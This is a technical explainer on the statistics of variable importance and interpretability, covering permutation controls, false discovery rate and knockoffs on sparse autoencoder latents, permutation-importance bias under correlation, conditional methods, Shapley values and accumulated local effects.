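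*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make an unnatural task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so a probe that only memorises each word's label does best. The control therefore measures only this shortcut, and a probe may be using a different one.

Researchers now design controls to test for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the activation's position. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. All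 50 probes in the main analysis beat that control, so position alone couldn't explain their accuracy. An auditor could test a deception probe in the same way, by shuffling labels only among prompts with the same topic or similar length.

### Limiting the share of false findings

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to correct for a search, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 20,000 latents, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0000025. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5 percent, but it misses many real, weak associations.

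When latents are correlated, the auditor can do better by shuffling the labels many times and recording the highest score in the whole search after each shuffle. A real score counts only if it exceeds 95 percent of those maxima. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) built this test into a tool for finding neurons that respond to particular concepts. They tried it on TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, using hospital emergency records and several hundred diagnosis codes. Fewer than 1 percent of the neurons passed the test for both the strength of their response and its specificity to one diagnosis.

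An auditor drawing up a list of leads can usually tolerate some false ones. The false discovery rate is the expected share of findings on such a list that are false. The usual way to keep it at or below a target $q$ is a procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $qk/m$, and reports the first $k$ latents.

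Suppose 200 of the 20,000 latents are truly associated with dishonest answers, strongly enough to pass any of these tests. Testing each latent at the 5 percent level yields about 1,190 hits, of which 83 percent are false. The procedure with $q = 0.1$ yields about 222 hits, of which about 10 percent are false. That 10 percent is an average over many audits, but when latents are correlated, the share of false hits in a single audit can be much higher.

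An easier safeguard is to test latents on fresh data. If the auditor picks five latents using half of the prompts and tests only those five on the other half at the 5 percent level, the expected number of false alarms is at most 0.25.

### How knockoffs work

These corrections need a valid p-value for each latent, which is hard to get if the auditor wants to know what a latent adds beyond all the others. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, avoid p-values by comparing each variable with a synthetic one, called a knockoff. Their method extends the one for linear models in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014). It has three steps when applied to latents.

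The auditor first generates a copy of every latent without looking at the labels. Swapping any set of latents with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all latents and copies unchanged, so the copies must keep the correlation structure of the originals. The shuffled copies that statisticians use with random forests don't meet this condition, because shuffling a variable breaks its correlations with the others. A useless variable correlated with a real cause could then easily score higher than its copy.

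Next, the auditor fits a single model that predicts the label from latents and copies together, and gives each latent a paired score

$$W_j = Z_j - \tilde{Z}_j$$

where $Z_j$ is the importance of latent $j$, for instance the size of its coefficient, and $\tilde{Z}_j$ is the importance of its copy. If a latent says nothing about the label beyond what the other latents reveal, it is interchangeable with its copy. Its score is then as likely to be negative as positive.

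The negative scores therefore indicate how many useless latents to expect among the positive ones. The auditor selects every latent with a score of at least $\tau$, the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of scores at or below } -t}{\text{number of scores at or above } t} \le q$$

If 60 latents score 0.2 or more and five score −0.2 or less, the estimated false share at that threshold is (5 + 1)/60, or 10 percent. With perfect copies, this rule keeps the false discovery rate at or below $q$ for any sample size and any relationship between latents and label.

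Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method selects either no latents or at least ten when the target is 10 percent. If only three latents carry information about a hidden behaviour, the auditor will almost always get an empty list, however strong those three are.

### Knockoffs on sparse autoencoder latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to an SAE with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-70M. He kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation and recorded their activations on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. At a 10 percent target, the method selected 129 latents with scores of at least 0.158. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25 percent of the 512 carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

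The conclusion about the 75 percent doesn't follow, because the method limits false selections but doesn't limit how many informative latents it misses. Enkhbayar's figures suggest there are more than 129 informative latents. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive and 180 were zero or negative. Useless latents should split evenly between positive and negative, so there should be no more than about 360 of them, which leaves at least 150 that carry information. The true number is higher if some informative latents scored below zero. That happens often when copies closely resemble their originals, and Candès and colleagues warn that the type of copy Enkhbayar used tends to resemble them closely when there are many variables. In addition, "useless" here only means adding no information beyond the other latents, so two latents that both track sentiment perfectly could each count as useless.

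The five most negative scores, down to −0.445, need no explanation beyond chance, although Enkhbayar also describes those latents as actively misleading. Under this method, useless latents are expected to get negative scores by chance. With 129 selections at a 10 percent target, the threshold rule allows up to eleven scores of −0.158 or less and uses their count to estimate how many of the 129 are false.

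The paper offers two further signs of quality. The selected latents' average score was 5.4 times the average absolute score of the rejected ones, but the method selected them for their high scores, and picking the top quarter of normally distributed noise would give a ratio of about 2. The classifier's 77.4 percent accuracy was measured on the sentences it was trained on, so it doesn't show how well the latents predict sentiment in new reviews.

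A more serious doubt is whether the 10 percent target holds. The guarantee requires copies drawn from the true distribution of the latents, and Enkhbayar drew them as if the latents followed a joint normal distribution. SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. Most of his top ten were active on more than half of the sentences, but the third-ranked latent was active on only 5 percent, so a normal distribution describes it poorly.

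Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, proved that the false discovery rate can rise in proportion to the errors in the assumed distribution. In a simulation in *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018), the rate reached 56 percent when the copies came from a single normal distribution but the data came from a mixture of several. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) reports that normal copies also failed to control the rate for 100 variables of which only 30 were nonzero at a time, a setting closer to SAE latents.

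However, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, proved that normal copies do control the false discovery rate in large samples for some scores that depend only on means and covariances. They found rates near the target in almost all cases on HIV genetic data, which is far from normally distributed. Enkhbayar's scores come from a logistic regression, which the proof doesn't directly cover. An auditor could check the method by keeping the real latents, generating artificial labels from a few of them, and counting how many of the selected latents are not among those few.

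The activity filter ignores the labels, so it doesn't invalidate the test, but it removes more than 98 percent of the dictionary. It would exclude a latent that responds only to a rare trigger phrase. Other studies of SAEs use similar filters. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) dropped latents that were rarely active or that stopped responding when the text was shortened. This removed 51 percent of the latents in SAEs with 65,000 and 79 percent in SAEs with a million.

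Even with perfect copies, the 129 latents would only be associated with the sentiment of the reviews. Words like "terrible" produce that association in a random network too, so some of the 129 might have counterparts in an untrained Pythia-70M. Running the same procedure on randomized versions of the model would give an idea of how many. Enkhbayar says that finding out whether the model uses any of these latents would take interventions on the model.

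## Why does permutation importance overrate correlated variables?

Permutation importance largely avoids the bias toward variables with many values, but it often overrates variables that are correlated with each other. Shuffling only one of them creates combinations of values that don't appear in the training data, so the model has to extrapolate. Its predictions for these combinations can be badly wrong because no training data constrained them, and the extra error raises the shuffled variable's importance score.

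*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are men and 60 of the women are pregnant. Shuffling the pregnancy column assigns about 30 of the pregnancies to men. The model's predictions for these pregnant men are arbitrary, but they count as much toward the importance score as its predictions for anyone else.

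Shuffling a variable sometimes makes nearly every record impossible. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes data on camera images in which density is calculated from size, width and length using a formula. Shuffling any of these four variables breaks the formula.

Ordinary correlations cause a milder version of the problem. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) plots 100 cases with two normally distributed variables correlated at 0.9, and many of the shuffled cases land far from any real one. In such data, the gap between the two values exceeds three of its standard deviations in fewer than 3 in 1,000 real cases. After shuffling, it exceeds that same threshold in about a third of cases.

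### Why a linear model is safe

A linear model predicts the outcome as a weighted sum of the variables, and its permutation scores don't depend on the correlations at all. Suppose an analyst fits the weights by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors, and uses squared error as the loss. Averaged over all possible shuffles of the $n$ training cases, the importance of variable $j$, added up over the cases, is

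$$E[n I_j] = 2\beta_j^2 \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j)^2$$

where $\beta_j$ is the variable's fitted coefficient, $x_{ij}$ its value for case $i$ and $\bar{x}_j$ its average.

Hooker and Mentch (2019) give a short proof in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*. Shuffling changes each case's prediction by $\beta_j$ times the change in the variable. The squares of these changes add up, on average, to the right-hand side of the formula. The only other part of the change in loss is a product of the model's original errors and the changes in its predictions. This averages to zero because least-squares errors add up to zero and are uncorrelated with every variable in the model.

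In a linear model, a variable's permutation importance depends only on its own coefficient and spread. The model does extrapolate to the shuffled cases, but its slopes are the same everywhere. If the true relationship is linear and the slopes are right, the predictions for impossible cases follow it too. Hooker and colleagues therefore argue that a large bias requires both correlated variables and a flexible model.

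### Ten variables with known coefficients

To test this, they simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten variables, each evenly spread between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. For this distribution, the theorem gives each variable a correct score of one sixth of its squared coefficient.

| Variables | Coefficient | Correct score |
|---|---|---|
| $x_{10}$ | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| $x_9$ | 1.2 | 0.240 |
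| $x_1$ to $x_5$ | 1.0 | 0.167 |
| $x_8$ | 0.8 | 0.107 |
| $x_7$ | 0.5 | 0.042 |
| $x_6$ | 0 | 0 |

They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases, and averaged the rankings over repeated simulations. When all ten variables were independent, the three kinds of model agreed on the correct order. They then set the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.9 and changed nothing else. The linear models kept the correct order, but the forests and networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and frequently above $x_9$, which has a larger one.

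In further simulations, Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8, so that both should rank below $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. They varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the sample size from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, even a weak correlation pushed the pair above the three stronger variables. Larger samples removed the effect of weak correlations but only reduced that of strong ones. Ranked from least to most important, the pair should have had an average rank of 4, because three variables with a coefficient of 0.8 share places 3 to 5. At high correlations, the pair's average rank never fell below 5.

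Analysts often select variables by dropping the one with the lowest score, refitting the model and repeating. If correlated variables have inflated scores, this procedure can keep two that carry much the same information and drop a better one.

### Forests make consistent errors, networks erratic ones

Hooker and colleagues traced the cause in a simpler example, in which the outcome was $x_1$ plus noise and $x_2$ had no effect but was correlated with $x_1$ at 0.9, so the two values tended to be low together or high together. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same final group, or leaf. A shuffled case with a low $x_1$ and a high $x_2$ has no training cases near it, so the training cases in its leaf must come from one end of the data or the other. If the tree split on $x_1$, the case is grouped with training cases where both values are low, and the prediction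 is about right. If the tree split on $x_2$, the case is grouped with training cases where both values are high, and the prediction is much too high.

Trees split on $x_2$ because it predicts the outcome almost as well as $x_1$ and a random forest considers only a random selection of variables at each split. Suppose the correct prediction for the shuffled case is 0.1, but a quarter of the trees predict 0.9 and the rest predict 0.1. The forest then predicts 0.3, which adds 0.04 to the squared error and so to the importance of $x_2$, even though $x_2$ has no effect.

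This doesn't fully explain why both variables rise when both matter equally. In the ten-variable simulation, a case with a high $x_1$ usually has a high $x_2$ too, so the outcome rises by about 1.9 for each unit of $x_1$, more than for $x_{10}$. The trees therefore split on the pair more often. Forests tend to understate a variable's effect near the ends of its range because they average over groups of cases, and the extra splits seem to reduce this bias for $x_1$ and $x_2$.

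The inflation in small samples was worst for the usual forest score, which measures the rise in each tree's error on the cases it wasn't trained on. The squared coefficient in the theorem may explain why. If half the trees used only $x_1$ and half used only $x_2$, each with a slope of 1.9, the average slope for each variable would be 0.95, close to the correct value of 1, but the average squared slope would be about 1.8 instead of 1.

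The networks had no such consistent tendency. When Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks on data from the simpler example, the networks' predictions varied much more away from the data than near it. Away from the data, a network's prediction can be too high or too low, but squared loss counts both as added error, so a useless variable still gains importance on average. An analyst can detect this by training several networks and comparing their predictions for the shuffled cases. This check is less useful for forests, because their predictions can be similar and all wrong.

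### When the bias is large, small or reversed

The result for networks has not been replicated in every setting. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-variable simulation with different software, and only the forests inflated the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Their networks explained about 99 percent of the variation in new data and gave the two variables roughly the same scores as when they are uncorrelated. Evidently, a flexible model that has learned a nearly linear relationship can extrapolate it well enough to avoid this inflation.

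The order was different on real data about Boston house prices, where a linear regression that included products of pairs of variables had the most inflated scores. The theorem doesn't cover such a model, because the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. This regression predicted new prices better than the network and the forest, yet shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised its squared error by about 220. Guessing the average price for every house would give an error of only 84. When Borgonovo and colleagues restricted the shuffling to values that were plausible given the other variables, the error rose by 0.72.

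Restricted shuffling measures a different quantity, so it would lower a correlated variable's score even in a perfect model. But that difference can't explain the regression's extreme predictions. During a calculation of SHAP values, for example, the same regression predicted −1,000 for a house worth 8.8 (in thousands of dollars). A forest can't make an error that large, because its predictions are averages of real prices. The forest's scores on the Boston data were much less affected.

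Whether more data removes the bias depends on whether the strange combinations are rare or impossible. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, worked out what a forest's permutation importance converges to as the dataset grows. They assumed that the forest learns the true relationship and that every combination of values has at least some minimum chance of occurring. Under these assumptions, if the variables' effects add up, a variable's usual score converges to twice the variance of its own effect, whatever the correlations. This agrees with the theorem for linear models.

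If the variables interact, the limit may not reflect which variables matter, because it includes a term that can grow with the dependence between variables and that, according to Bénard and colleagues, has no clear interpretation. If some combinations of values never occur, such as male and pregnant, the forest has no training data for them however large the dataset.

Correlation can also lower a permutation score. *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026), which applies machine learning to topology, warns that shuffling one of two nearly identical variables may barely worsen the model's predictions, because the model can get similar information from the other. Suppose the outcome rises by 1 for each unit of $x_1$, and $x_2$ is almost a copy of $x_1$. A model that gives each a coefficient of 0.5 predicts about as well as one that uses $x_1$ alone. But the score scales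 with the square of the coefficient, so each variable gets only a quarter of the importance $x_1$ would have alone.

All of this is a bias if the goal is to estimate the variable's role in the true relationship, as it is for Hooker and colleagues. For an auditor studying one fixed model, the score is accurate, as it was for the model that predicts $X_1 - X_2$, but most of that score may come from inputs that never occur.

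### Testing a score for extrapolation

An analyst could check each score by refitting the model without the variable, but this is slow when there are many variables. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) proposes a test for random forests that shows which scores need this check. The test measures how far shuffling moves the cases from the training data that the forest uses to predict them.

Before training, the analyst adds a baseline variable of random numbers between 0 and 1, which is independent of everything else. After shuffling variable $j$, the analyst sends each case through every tree, finds the training cases in the leaf where it lands, and computes its average distance to them. A large distance means that the forest is predicting from cases unlike the one in question. The analyst then does the same after shuffling the baseline. The test statistic for $m$ cases is

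$$s_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(D_i^{(j)} - D_i^{(B)}\Big)$$

where $D_i^{(j)}$ is the distance for case $i$ after shuffling variable $j$ and $D_i^{(B)}$ the distance after shuffling the baseline.

The null hypothesis is that the two distances are equal on average, meaning that shuffling the variable causes no more extrapolation than shuffling independent noise. To get a p-value, the analyst randomly swaps the two distances within each pair many times and compares the resulting statistics with the original.

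Foote and Krizanc tried the test on simulated datasets of 500 cases and eight variables with equal coefficients. When two variables had a correlation of 0.75, their p-values were mostly between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-value for each independent variable was well above 0.5. The test also flagged the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which are dependent but uncorrelated, so a check of correlations would have missed them.

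In another simulation, six of the eight variables formed two correlated groups of three. Permutation importance ranked the two independent variables last, but conditional permutation, which shuffles a variable only among cases with similar values on related variables, ranked them first. The test flagged only the six correlated variables. It detected weak dependence much less reliably. When three variables were correlated at 0.25, their scores were slightly inflated, but the middle half of the p-values ran from roughly 0.3 to 0.75.

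The evidence that a low p-value means an inflated score is weaker than these results suggest. Foote and Krizanc treated the conditional permutation score as the true importance, and the gap between it and the ordinary permutation score as inflation. But a gap appears even without extrapolation error. In a linear model with exactly the right coefficients, a correlation of 0.75 between two variables reduces the conditional score to 44 percent of the ordinary one. Low p-values may therefore coincide with large gaps partly because dependence between variables affects both.

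The p-values also need careful interpretation. If the baseline were a perfect comparison, an independent variable's p-values would centre on 0.5, but several of the medians were higher. Foote and Krizanc themselves advise against relying on the usual 0.05 threshold. The distances also depend on units, so converting a variable from metres to kilometres could prevent the test from detecting extrapolation in that variable without changing the forest's predictions.

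The test's main limitation is that it works less well with many variables, because all distances become similar and unusual cases no longer stand out. In simulations with 50 to 150 cases, the p-values of dependent variables rose steadily as the number of variables grew from 10 to 250, and none of the other distance measures that Foote and Krizanc tried prevented this. They suggest first combining the variables into a few summary components. For a prostate cancer dataset, they kept the 630 most variable of 12,600 genes and reduced these to seven components. The three components with the lowest p-values also had the largest gaps between ordinary and conditional importance. However, the scores then describe combinations of genes instead of single genes.

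The procedure doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, which have no leaves to identify the training cases used for a prediction. Ablating one component of a network can also create combinations of activations that never occur in normal use, so an auditor needs another way to detect them.

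## What do conditional methods measure, and when do they underrate a variable?

Conditional methods measure what a variable adds to the information in the other variables. Because they compare a model's predictions on realistic cases, they largely avoid the extrapolation that inflates permutation importance. But when two variables carry nearly the same information, both can score close to zero, even if the model relies heavily on them.

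*Conditional variable importance for random forests* illustrates the idea with hospitals. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also have more deaths, because some hospitals treat sicker patients, who are more likely to have complications and to die. The correlation disappears among patients who were equally ill. The complication rate therefore helps to predict deaths on its own, but adds little once the analyst knows how ill the patients were.

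### Shuffling only among similar cases

Conditional permutation shuffles a variable only among cases that are alike on related variables. For example, it would shuffle pregnancy status only among patients of the same sex. Strobl and colleagues introduced the method for random forests in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (2008). Their four-step procedure uses the forest's own trees to identify similar cases.

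1. For each tree, measure the accuracy on the cases the tree didn't train on.
2. Collect every cut the tree makes on the other variables of interest, and extend each cut across the whole dataset. Together the cuts form a grid of cells.
3. Shuffle the variable within each cell and measure the accuracy again.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first, and average over the trees.

An ordinary shuffle breaks the variable's links to both the outcome and the other variables, and breaking either link can produce a high score. A conditional shuffle is meant to preserve the link to the other variables, so the score should be about zero if the variable adds no information about the outcome beyond what those variables provide.

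The analyst must choose which variables to condition on. The 2008 simulations used those with a correlation of at least 0.2 with the variable being scored. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) treats this threshold as a setting that moves the score between a variable's importance on its own and its importance given the others. Two analysts who use different thresholds are therefore estimating different quantities.

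The original simulation had twelve variables, and the first four were correlated with each other at 0.9. Ordinary permutation greatly overrated the correlated variables. After conditioning, two of them scored about the same as two independent variables with coefficients of the same size. With full conditioning and a model with exactly the right coefficients, each should score only about 13 percent as much as its independent counterpart. The grid was probably too coarse to remove all of the correlation, which left the scores somewhere between ordinary and fully conditional importance.

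### Dropping a variable and training again

Another approach, the leave-one-covariate-out score, measures how much worse predictions get when the analyst drops the variable and retrains the model. The analyst trains and tests the new model on real cases, so it never has to predict for unrealistic ones.

Permute-and-relearn is similar to dropping a variable and retraining, but the analyst shuffles the variable in the training data instead of removing it. The new model learns to ignore the shuffled variable. Shuffling keeps the number of variables the same in both models, which makes their errors easier to compare. Hooker and colleagues showed that the two methods estimate the same quantity for squared error and a model that has learned the true relationship. In their ten-variable simulation, both methods and conditional permutation ranked the variables in the same order.

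In data on hourly bicycle rentals, Hooker and colleagues found that temperature looked important under the usual random forest score but quite unimportant under permute-and-relearn. The records also contain a "feels-like" temperature, from which the retrained model can probably get most of the same information.

Retraining can also make useless variables look important. Hooker and colleagues added groups of noise variables, each correlated at 0.7 with one of ten original variables, and tested whether each group improved predictions. The test should have raised a false alarm about 5 percent of the time, but with permute-and-relearn the rate was often well above that, especially for large groups. Shuffling had broken the noise variables' correlations with the original ones, and those correlations can help a forest predict even when they add no information. Drawing replacements from the correct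 conditional distribution brought the rate back to about 5 percent, as did using knockoffs. Hooker and colleagues therefore consider it best to draw conditional replacements and then retrain, although this takes the most work.

### When two variables share their information

A model with two variables shows how far the scores can diverge. Let the outcome be

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + \text{noise}$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation $r$. Suppose the model has learned this formula exactly, so that extrapolation causes no errors.

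The ordinary permutation importance of $x_1$ is 2 regardless of the correlation, because in a linear model this importance equals twice the squared coefficient times the variable's variance.

Conditional permutation draws the replacement for $x_1$ from cases with the same $x_2$. Among those cases, the variance of $x_1$ is only $1-r^2$, so the error rises by $2(1-r^2)$.

If the analyst drops $x_1$ and retrains, the new model can use $x_2$ to predict $x_1$. The best prediction is $r x_2$, so the new coefficient on $x_2$ is $1+r$ and the error rises by $1-r^2$. This is half the conditional permutation score because the original model still applies its coefficient to the permuted value of $x_1$, while the new model doesn't use $x_1$ at all. Permute-and-relearn also gives $1-r^2$ in large samples.

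| Correlation | Shuffle $x_1$ | Shuffle $x_1$ among cases with the same $x_2$ | Drop $x_1$ and retrain | Shuffle both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 7.6 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 7.96 |

The same scores apply to $x_2$. At a correlation of 0.99, an analyst who reads the conditional scores one at a time might discard both variables, and with them all of the model's information about the outcome. Hooker and colleagues call this the compensation effect, because each variable can compensate for the loss of the other. The effect can also change a ranking. An independent third variable with a coefficient of only 0.5 has a conditional permutation score of 0.5, which puts it above both $x_1$ and $x_2$ when their correlation is 0.9.

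In a linear model, the analyst can correct for the effect exactly by dividing the conditional score by $1-r^2$. The correction is not exact for other models, and it becomes unstable when the correlation is close to 1, because it then divides any small error in the score by a number near zero.

### Scoring variables as a group

A more general remedy is to shuffle correlated variables together. The analyst moves each case's values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a pair, which preserves their correlation but breaks their link to the outcome. The error rises by $4(1+r)$, twice the variance of $x_1 + x_2$. The last column of the table lists this increase, which shows the group's importance clearly even when neither variable seems to matter alone.

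Individual scores can't replace this calculation. If the correlation is −0.9, $x_1$ and $x_2$ nearly cancel out, and the joint score is only 0.4. But each variable still has an ordinary permutation score of 2 and a conditional score of 0.38, the same as at +0.9. Hooker and Mentch note that none of the single-variable scores they discuss is enough to recover the joint score. They think the most reliable check for compensation is to remove or shuffle pairs of variables and then retrain the model.

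Choosing the groups is difficult. Twenty variables make 190 pairs, but 20,000 latents make about 200 million, and a search over pairs can miss a group of three near-copies because the third still compensates for the other two. An analyst would have to group variables by their correlations first and then score each group. Shuffling a group can also create unrealistic cases if its members are correlated with variables outside it.

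### Which score should an analyst believe?

Ordinary permutation measures how much a fixed model's predictions depend on a variable when it changes by itself. Dropping the variable and retraining measures what it adds to the other variables. Conditional permutation combines features of both, because it tests the original model but uses only the variation in the variable that the others can't explain.

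Suppose a lender's model uses ethnicity directly, and postcode almost determines ethnicity. The conditional score for ethnicity would be tiny, and an auditor who relied on it could miss that the model uses a protected attribute. But a lender who wants to know whether removing ethnicity would change the decisions much needs the score from retraining the model without it. A low score there would be a warning that postcode can take ethnicity's place.

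Statisticians disagree about whether extrapolation is a worse error than underrating a variable. Hooker and colleagues, who want to learn about the true relationship, recommend conditional methods or retraining. Zhu and Apley want to interpret a given model, and they consider underrating its important variables just as serious.

A high score may be useful even when the variable has no effect of its own. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010) points out that correlated genetic markers can help researchers locate the variant responsible for a disease. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* calls such scores "not outright wrong", though they may surprise anyone used to regression coefficients.

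### Shapley values have the same problem

A Shapley value is a variable's share of a single prediction. To compute it, the analyst reveals the variables one at a time, records how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages over every possible order. For $M$ variables, the value of variable $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_R \big[v(S_R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_R)\big]$$

where $R$ is one order, $S_R$ is the set of variables revealed before $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the variables in $S$ are known.

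The formula leaves open how to fill in the unknown variables. Marginal (or interventional) Shapley values use values from random cases, which can produce impossible combinations, while conditional (or observational) Shapley values use values from cases that match the known variables.

The conditional version can give credit to a variable that the model doesn't use. Suppose the model's prediction equals $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, both variables average 0, and their correlation is 0.9. When both equal 2, revealing $x_2$ first raises the expected prediction from 0 to 1.8, because a high $x_2$ suggests a high $x_1$. Revealing it second changes nothing. $x_2$ gets the average of these two changes, 0.9, and $x_1$ gets the remaining 1.1. The marginal version gives all 2 to $x_1$. Whether or not this is a mistake, conditional permutation avoids it, because replacing the value of an unused variable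 never changes a prediction.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index wasn't in the model, so its marginal Shapley values were zero, but it received credit under conditional Shapley values because it is correlated with variables in the model.

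They argue that marginal values are true to the model and conditional values are true to the data, and that the right choice depends on the purpose. For loan applicants, they used each kind of value to rank the variables behind a model's prediction, then set the top-ranked variables to their averages. Using the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much more than using the conditional ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal value is exactly how much the prediction changes when a variable is set to its average. The test shows what marginal values measure, but it doesn't show that real applicants could change one variable without changing others.

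Chen and colleagues' second experiment used 1,000 gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only a few variables from each correlated group. The conditional ranking identified more of the 40 genes because it assigned importance to genes the lasso had left out. Marginal values did about as well when they switched to an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated variables.

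*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal values for almost every use, because conditional values confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management, where marginal ones can give highly correlated variables implausibly large shares. Marginal values suit an auditor who asks what a model computes. But conditional values can also provide a useful lead, since Chen and colleagues note that they may reveal when a model depends on a sensitive variable through its correlates, though a simple check of the correlations might reveal this too.

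### Estimating what is realistic

To use any conditional method that replaces a variable's values, an analyst must know which values are plausible given the other variables. The analyst can calculate this in a simulation but has to estimate it in real data, and errors in the estimate can make the importance score too high or too low.

In the two-variable model with a correlation of 0.9, the exact conditional permutation score is 0.38. Splitting the cases into two groups at the median of $x_2$ and shuffling $x_1$ within each group gives a score of 0.97, and using four equal groups gives 0.61. Coarse groups contain cases that differ a lot on $x_2$, so shuffling within them still causes some extrapolation.

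As groups get finer, they soon have too few cases to shuffle. Cutting each of ten variables once makes 1,024 cells, so a dataset of 1,000 cases has about one case per cell. The variable being scored then gets a score near zero, whatever its role. Zhu and Apley warn that analysts who condition on many variables must use large cells, which brings back the extrapolation they wanted to avoid. The forest method limits the problem by using only the cuts in one tree at a time, but this leaves some of the correlation in place.

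Conditional Shapley values are even harder to estimate, because they need an estimate for every set of known variables, and thirty variables have more than a billion such sets. Chen and colleagues assumed a normal distribution and sampled the sets, but the calculation for the gene data still took six hours on a laptop, compared with seconds to fit the elastic net.

Foote and Krizanc describe conditional permutation as effective for datasets of up to about 500 cases but impractical for much larger ones. Retraining avoids modeling the variables' distribution, but it requires a new model for each variable, or 12,600 models for their prostate cancer data. The new models may also work differently from the one the auditor is investigating.

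### Adding up small changes

In December 2025, Zhu and Apley proposed a score intended to avoid both extrapolation and compensation. It uses accumulated local effects, which measure how a model's prediction changes when a variable moves a short distance from its real value.

The analyst divides the variable's range into intervals with equal numbers of cases. For each case, the analyst sets the variable to the top and then the bottom of its interval, leaves everything else alone, and records the difference between the two predictions. Averaging these differences within each interval and adding them up from left to right gives a curve:

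$$g_j(x) = \sum_{k \le k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in N_k}\big[f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j})\big]$$

Here $N_k$ is the set of $n_k$ cases in interval $k$, which runs from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$. The vector $x_{i,-j}$ contains case $i$'s values on the other variables, and $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$. The importance of variable $j$ is the variance of this curve across the data.

In the two-variable model, raising $x_1$ by 0.1 always raises the prediction by 0.1, so the curve is a straight line with slope 1. Its variance is 1 at any correlation. A variable that the model ignores gets a score of 0. The score therefore ranks the variables in a linear model in the same order as ordinary permutation, but without moving any case far from the data.

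Averaging can hide interactions, because a variable that raises some predictions and lowers others may have a flat average curve. Zhu and Apley also join the individual differences into separate curves and measure the variance across all of them. In the bicycle data, the working-day indicator ranked fifth of ten by average effect but second by this total effect. The morning and evening peaks in rentals occur only on working days, so the variable mostly changes the effect of the hour.

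This second score depends on how the analyst pairs the differences. Pairing the smallest with the smallest and the largest with the largest is fast, but it exaggerates the importance of variables in forests, whose predictions change abruptly. Pairing cases that are similar on the other variables mostly fixes this.

Zhu and Apley tested the new scores on 100 neural networks, each trained on 200 cases with two highly correlated variables of about equal importance. All the methods were about right on average, but permutation and marginal Shapley scores varied two to four times as much as the new scores, relative to their averages. In one run, the two variables had Shapley scores of 0.689 and 0.005. In a test with 10,000 cases and four variables, ordinary permutation ranked the variables correctly for a neural network but not for a random forest, while the new scores ranked them correctly for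 both. The new scores took at most about three seconds per variable, compared with 10 to 60 seconds for permutation and 12 to 40 minutes for Shapley values.

These comparisons assume that a variable's importance is its effect in the model's formula. Conditional scores are wrong by that definition, and Zhu and Apley left them out of the numerical tests. An analyst who wants to know whether a variable is redundant would still have to retrain the model, because near-copies also get high accumulated-local-effects scores.

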